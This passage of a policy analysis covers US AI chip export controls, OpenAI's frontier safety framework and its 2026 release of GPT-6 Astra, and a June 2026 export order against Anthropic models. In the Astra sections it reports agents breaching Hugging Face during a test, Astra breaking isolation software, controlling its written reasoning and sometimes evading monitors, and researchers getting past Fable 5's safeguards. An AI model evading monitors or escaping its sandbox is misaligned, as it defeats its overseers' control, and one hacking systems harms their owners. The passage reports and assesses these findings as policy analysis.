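Governments can also act before a model exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the United States has some say over who gets them. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. This is an indirect form of containment, because the licence covers the chips and not any model trained on them.

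Export controls suit chips better than they suited encryption. A reader overseas could scan the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy from a printed book, but nobody can copy a chip that way. The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and customs officers can count and seize them. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are more like Pretty Good Privacy. US officials thought weights would be even harder to contain than chips because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

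### How the rules measure a chip

An exporter checks the chip's performance against a published threshold, then the destination, then who owns the buyer. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS may presume approval or denial, or judge each case on its merits. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the US claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology.

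The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to chips that had both processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which slowed the connections without reducing processing power. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added one for processing power per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, an advantage for running trained models.

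| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025; halt reversed in July |
| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

### From missiles to models

The first reasons for the controls were military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that China was using advanced computing to plan operations faster and more accurately, improve calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. These are all accelerant arguments, since China had weapons and surveillance before it had AI chips.

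Accelerant framings usually lead to absorption, but this one led to something close to a ban. No American agency can inspect a Chinese missile laboratory or prosecute its staff, so there was little existing oversight that could absorb the problem. The bureau could have restricted only military buyers, but it argued that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell how a chip will be used.

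Some of these reasons look weak when judged by how much risk the chips add. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, using computers far slower than a modern phone, so the newest chips could at most improve an arsenal it already has. The case for controls is stronger for autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis, where computing matters more.

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), put more emphasis on AI models, warning that those trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. It also covered more countries and introduced a headquarters test, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere.

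Companies had complained that the 2022 rule was so complicated that small exporters would stop legitimate sales as a precaution, and some wanted more time to prepare. The bureau simplified parts of the rule but defended introducing it quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That argument is fair for hardware, which remains useful for years after exports are restricted.

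By December 2024, American export controls had come to target AI itself, with new rules that aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Impairing the chip industry has a security purpose, because a country that makes its own chips can ignore American licence requirements. It would also protect American companies from competition, and the rules don't separate the two benefits.

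### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published its most ambitious chip rule in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then made exceptions according to the buyer's country:

- **Tier 1**, the United States and 18 allies, kept almost unrestricted access.
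- **Tier 2**, which was most of the world, got quotas. The basic allocation was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year needed no licence.
- **Tier 3**, the countries under US arms embargoes plus Macau, still faced a presumption of denial. This tier included China and Russia.

Tier 2 included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO. Fear of Chinese missiles only partly explains their inclusion, through the risk that someone would resell the chips to China. According to Gibson Dunn, the quotas for approved data centres in Tier 2 were also meant to keep those centres about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. The Framework therefore used a new-class framing, treating the ability to train such models as something to guard in itself, even in friendly countries.

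The rule was also industrial policy. It required a Tier 1 company with the broadest authorisation to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries, and an American one to keep at least half in the United States.

The Framework also contained the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. That much computation would take 50,000 H100s about two months at 40% of their top speed. Most of the world would face a presumption of denial, though companies based in Tier 1 could store weights in Tier 2 data centres that met strict security standards.

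Two exemptions limited the control. It did not cover published weights, so a company that could not send its model to a customer in Beijing could still legally publish it for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, with power measured by training computation. If someone released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence. This was in effect a marginal-risk rule whose baseline rose whenever a more powerful open model was released. There is little point in guarding what anyone can download, but the rule also meant that a foreign developer could loosen the American control by publishing a large enough model.

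### A rescission in two steps

The Framework's main requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it considered too complicated and bad for innovation. Seven Republican senators had argued that the rule would push other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

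Accounts differ on when the rule ended because the May 2025 announcement did not repeal it. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the new requirements and promised a formal notice. In February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House for review, apparently to replace parts of the Framework, and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The formal repeal took effect only on November 19, 2026, as part of another rule.

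The delay caused a problem because the Framework had absorbed the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips. Once the bureau stopped enforcing the Framework, exporters could reasonably wonder whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore still needed a licence. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such a subsidiary still needed one, and that the old requirement had applied all along.

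Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap, but they took a year to state their reading of the law clearly.

### Selling to China

The policy on direct sales changed even faster. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August, Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

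In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. The rule came nine months after the government halted sales of the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power.

The conditions served different purposes. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists checks on customers and remote access, which are security measures, and proof that American buyers have enough chips, which protects domestic supply. The chips must also be tested in the United States, where the government can collect a 25% tariff that raises revenue but doesn't reduce their military usefulness.

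The January rule also allowed a company in Beijing to have its application for H200s considered on the merits, while the same company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. If the concern is Chinese access to computing power, it is hard to see why the chips would be safer in China than in Singapore.

Chinese officials had already urged companies to avoid the H20. In February 2026, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow the chips to be imported.

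### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips that no one could legally ship to China.

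Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, made the issue urgent. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China itself, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

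The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of resale, but exempts sales to American-owned buyers if the seller meets reporting requirements.

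"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. But they could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, based on the 2.8 million hours on similar chips that the Chinese company reported using in 2024.

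The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout. A footnote explains that an executive order substituted the term for "Artificial Intelligence". The wording makes the rule's framing confusing because it sounds like an extreme form of new-class framing, while the harms the rule names are familiar: more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because they don't pose the same threat.

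The rule deleted the control on model weights, the part of the Framework that most clearly treated frontier models as a new class of danger. Meanwhile, the government has tightened the controls on chips. It is still willing to restrict models, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, but it now has no standing export control written for weights.

### What the controls achieved

The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China 15%, though its data covered only a fraction of all systems. Chinese companies also pay middlemen for smuggled chips and train models on rented chips in other countries, which they would be unlikely to do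 if they could get enough good chips at home.

Chinese manufacturers have not filled the gap so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, which implies Kessler's figure was too low. But Nvidia is growing too, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's total computing power output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment and high-speed memory probably account for much of this shortfall.

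The results are less impressive for the models themselves. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Some estimates quoted in the cryptography dispute put the gap at only 90 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the first rule. A better threshold in 2022 would have stopped sales of those chips, so this doesn't prove that chip controls cannot work. But it does show how much a good team could do with a modest number of chips, and anyone can learn from the methods DeepSeek published.

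Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there legally that year. If the smuggled chips were all as powerful as an H100, 140,000 of them would provide nearly as much processing power as the million H20s. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor or a major source of China's AI chips.

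Chipmakers have reported large losses. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the April 2025 halt, could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD expected charges of up to $800 million. Nvidia could afford these losses, since it had revenue of $44 billion in the quarter of the halt. Much of its charge came from the sudden change of policy, because it had built the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 rule and was left with stock it couldn't easily sell elsewhere.

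Over the longer term, export controls also shrink the market for American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern about losing the market is serious. Chinese developers who write their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia, and their purchases fund Huawei's next generation of chips. The same thing happened under export controls on encryption, when buyers abroad could turn to hundreds of foreign products. Advanced chips are much harder to make than encryption products, so the shift to foreign suppliers should take longer.

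On this evidence, the controls have limited China's computing power but have produced only a modest lead in models. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. It might have closed completely, or Chinese companies might be about where they are now, with bigger data centres and more customers.

The value of a few months' lead depends on the framing. It would make little difference to a nuclear arsenal more than sixty years old, but it could matter a great deal if a new model can find flaws in most of the world's software and defenders use the time to fix them. The new-class framing therefore makes a better case for chip controls than the military reasons the government gave in 2022. It also makes the security of weights more important, because a thief who copied a finished model would benefit from all the chips used to train it. The Framework's storage standards addressed that risk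 for weights held abroad. Without them, protection depends largely on each developer's choices.

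## Company safety frameworks and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Chip controls influence who can train a powerful model, but once the model exists, its developer usually decides who may use it and how. Many large developers have published a frontier safety framework to guide those decisions. OpenAI's framework includes both the accelerant and new-class framings as two thresholds, each with its own rule. In September 2026, the company classified a model as above the higher threshold for the first time and released it two days later.

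### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has a High capability if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors" for such harm, and a Critical capability if it could realistically open a "qualitatively new threat vector". The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High as amplifying existing pathways to harm and Critical as introducing unprecedented ones.

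OpenAI may develop a model rated High under suitable security, but must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because someone might steal it or it might do damage itself. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

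| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Produces working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
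| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Designing a new pathogen fits the definition of Critical well, but some of the other entries fit it less well. A model can reach Critical in biology by making an agent that regulators already know about, and human experts wrote zero-day exploits for hardened systems long before AI could. In cybersecurity, the unprecedented part would be how many systems one model could break into and how few people it would need. Judge Easterbrook might have called that movement along a cost continuum. OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe, which has so far been unlikely because skilled hackers are scarce.

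### What "net new" means

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that follow the risk closely.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021.
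5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The "net new" test covers much more than new-class capabilities. An outcome counts if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Suppose a ransomware attack on a thousand hospitals would have taken 200 skilled people in 2021 and a model lets five people do it. The attack would be net new even though ransomware already existed. This is a marginal-risk test, and it has to be, because otherwise OpenAI could not track the accelerants it puts in the High category.

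The fixed date is the test's best feature. If a developer compares every model with the tools of 2021, a large change cannot build up unnoticed through many small ones, as it can with medical devices. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical each year. By late 2026, an attacker who can't get OpenAI's newest model can use last year's or a competitor's, so the gap between the new model and 2021 tools overstates what withholding the new model would achieve. The date is only an example in the general criterion, though it is a firm part of the High threshold for biology.

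The criteria left out persuasion, which OpenAI's first framework had included. The company decided in 2025 that the risks of persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would handle them by limiting political use of its products, investigating misuse, and supporting state laws on labelling AI content. This absorption approach is reasonable for a single misleading advertisement. But political manipulation could do great damage through many small effects over several years, and a framework designed around sudden or irreversible harm is poorly suited to detecting it.

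OpenAI addressed persuasion again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among its systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### If a rival releases first

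Another clause of the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also judge that loosening would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

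This makes some sense. If anyone can get working exploits from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to write them, and its refusals still hinder people who repair software. The AI Diffusion Framework's control on model weights rested on the same reasoning, exempting closed models weaker than the best open one.

But the least careful developer would then help set the standard for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 50% and still be more protective than its rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself assesses that condition. Rivals can therefore shift the baseline for safeguards, although the baseline for capability thresholds is fixed. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not invoke the clause.

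### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI had already slowed some of its research when it began to worry about Astra. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, AI agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company's August and September posts describe two overlapping sets of precautions, one prompted by the breach and the other by Astra's test results.

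| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | The breach |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet tighter security rules, and began monitoring all use of tools by Astra | Astra's test results |
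| August 18 | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra | New safety and security rules were in place |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra with limits on advanced cyber work | The September 1 decision |

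OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

The breach also exposed a weakness in having two thresholds. OpenAI had not rated the model involved Critical, yet it caused harm during testing before release, so an accelerant can apparently need containment inside the laboratory too. The rules for High required protection against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, but only for large-scale internal use. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates High.

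### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new rules. By August 18, some training and testing was running under those rules, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold.

OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the framework's wording, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It published a list of new safeguards on August 7 and did not formally rate the model Critical until September 1, when it also declared the safeguards good enough. On this reading, OpenAI never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests that showed what the model could do.

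This defence is not fully convincing. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that practice, the rule on halting should have applied from August 7. OpenAI has also not published a general standard for Critical safeguards. The 2025 framework gives examples only for High, and the public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report. Outsiders can see much of what OpenAI did, but they can't compare it with a standard written beforehand.

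The framework does not seem to have changed in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, the company was still promising to "evolve" it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI's September 1 announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version. Almost four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. OpenAI therefore used the old definition of Critical but developed the safeguards as it went.

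### The evidence for the rating

Astra is clearly much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is less clear that Astra met the exact definition of Critical when OpenAI applied the label.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. The score is less informative than it looks, because the model may have seen some of the answers in training, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

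| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking through software of the kind OpenAI uses to isolate models | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with several stages | 59% average success | 27% |

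OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, though the experts later found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

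These results are impressive, but the threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular, a security company that ran the last two tests in the table, found serious flaws in databases, browsers and phones. However, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. OpenAI may have meant something less strict by "hardened", but the discrepancy still matters because the rating depends on that word.

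A model can also reach Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Stronger evidence for this came in December, three months after the rating. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in 11 of 12 runs, and a technical fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

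The rating was a sensible precaution, because tests can easily miss a model's capabilities. But the evidence does not settle whether Astra is a new class of danger. When OpenAI assessed possible catastrophes, such as a major attack on the financial system, it framed Astra as an accelerant by asking whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort required. The official British reaction to GPT-6.2 Astra was also partly one of absorption. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

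### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search their own software and widely used open-source code for flaws. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic released a safer version more widely.

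OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most dangerous abilities. The ordinary version can help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but it refuses most requests to write exploits. Vetted defenders can apply for fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Its less restricted setting, Daybreak Blue, was initially open only to a small group of testers.

In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to prove that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% for Astra with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work beyond the programme's intended scope.

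Daybreak partly succeeds in restricting one dangerous ability without restricting the model's other abilities. Glasswing kept Mythos Preview from people who had no interest in hacking, whereas Daybreak let them use Astra straight away. But Daybreak relies on safeguards that a determined user will try to defeat, and on OpenAI keeping control of the model. Neither approach would work for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its restrictions.

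Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. The real risk should be lower, because other systems check the model's output and OpenAI can ban suspicious users. Four outside companies looked for a serious way around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI's automated searches found new ways to get the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

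The safeguards against Astra acting on its own are harder to judge. OpenAI relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, but Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety rules, so the overall risk might still have fallen.

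These precautions also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits would block some useful defensive work and that the monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. A small software company without Daybreak access could therefore have a flaw that Astra is able to demonstrate but is blocked from demonstrating. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere before the company gets access, the company would be worse off than if OpenAI had released everything at once.

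### How other companies treat uplift and novelty

In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed plans to halt development among the features that companies' policies shared. The policies differ in how they separate uplift from novelty:

| Framework | Uplift | Novelty | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: increases an existing risk | Critical: opens a route to harm with no precedent | Do not release a High model; halt development of a Critical one |
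| Meta, February 2025 | High: significantly helps with a catastrophic scenario | Critical: would uniquely enable one | Do not release a High model; stop development of a Critical one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives attackers enough help to add severe expected harm | No separate level for misuse | Do not release until a review finds the risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Helps people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Helps expert teams make new weapons with the potential to do more damage than Covid | No general promise to pause |

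OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta, including "net new". Meta's test for Critical is stricter in that a model must "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that only made the catastrophe much cheaper to cause would not obviously qualify. Meta has since revised its framework. Its threshold for finding zero-days faster than defenders can patch them depends on defences as well as the model, so better patching could bring the same model back below the threshold.

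Google DeepMind mostly asks how much expected harm a model adds, which avoids arguments over whether the harm is new. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two companies had much the same evidence, so they probably decided differently because their criteria differ.

Anthropic's policy distinguishes known from novel weapons in biology and chemistry but has no comparable pair of thresholds for hacking. When the company withheld Mythos Preview, which it said its policy had not required, it contained a capability without first having to classify it.

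Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not control a model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on rivals is similar, although Anthropic applied it to pausing training and OpenAI to the strength of its safeguards.

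### Who chooses the baseline?

All these frameworks let a company choose a baseline that makes its own model look safe. OpenAI instead chose 2021, and almost any modern model looks dangerous next to the tools of that year. The company also rated Astra Critical, though the evidence was debatable and the rating brought delays and bad publicity. OpenAI might benefit from advertising how powerful its model is, but if it had only wanted an easy release, it could reasonably have kept the rating at High.

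The objection is stronger for the tests. In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical, partly because it scored below the warning level on all four tests of advanced design. OpenAI had just introduced three of those tests, after consulting 14 outside experts, and it describes their warning levels as preliminary and difficult to set. It also had sound reasons for retiring two older tests, on which Astra also scored low. Still, OpenAI chose the questions and the warning levels in the same document that reported the results. For self-improvement, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

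OpenAI has even more discretion over what counts as a sufficient safeguard. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. In 2025 the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that even the standard for High was very vague and left unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI did not resolve this complaint when it released Astra, because it gave no figure for the remaining risk it would accept.

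Outside testing helps, as Irregular's report shows. OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets even though it was hard to reconcile with the Critical rating. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements across the industry. Shared tests would make it harder for a developer to pick a convenient baseline, provided that an outsider also set the pass marks before seeing the results.

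## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. The licence requirement briefly took away Anthropic's power to decide for itself when its models were safe to release, a power OpenAI later exercised with Astra.

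Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking.

### Eighteen days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
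| June 2 | Trump signs an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
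| June 26 | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The June 2 order was less strict than earlier ideas. National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett had talked of vetting AI models like new drugs, and in May Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft hours beforehand. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added the clause stating that the order does not require a licence. The White House assigned the NSA director to decide which models are powerful enough to need review, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Agencies had until August 1 to set this up, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 one week after the order.

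Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. One official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side gave a different account, saying the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

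The ban on foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Two weeks later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the order for the first time. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement. The letter covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, for vetted users. The public version followed after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had found.

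### Can using a model be an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

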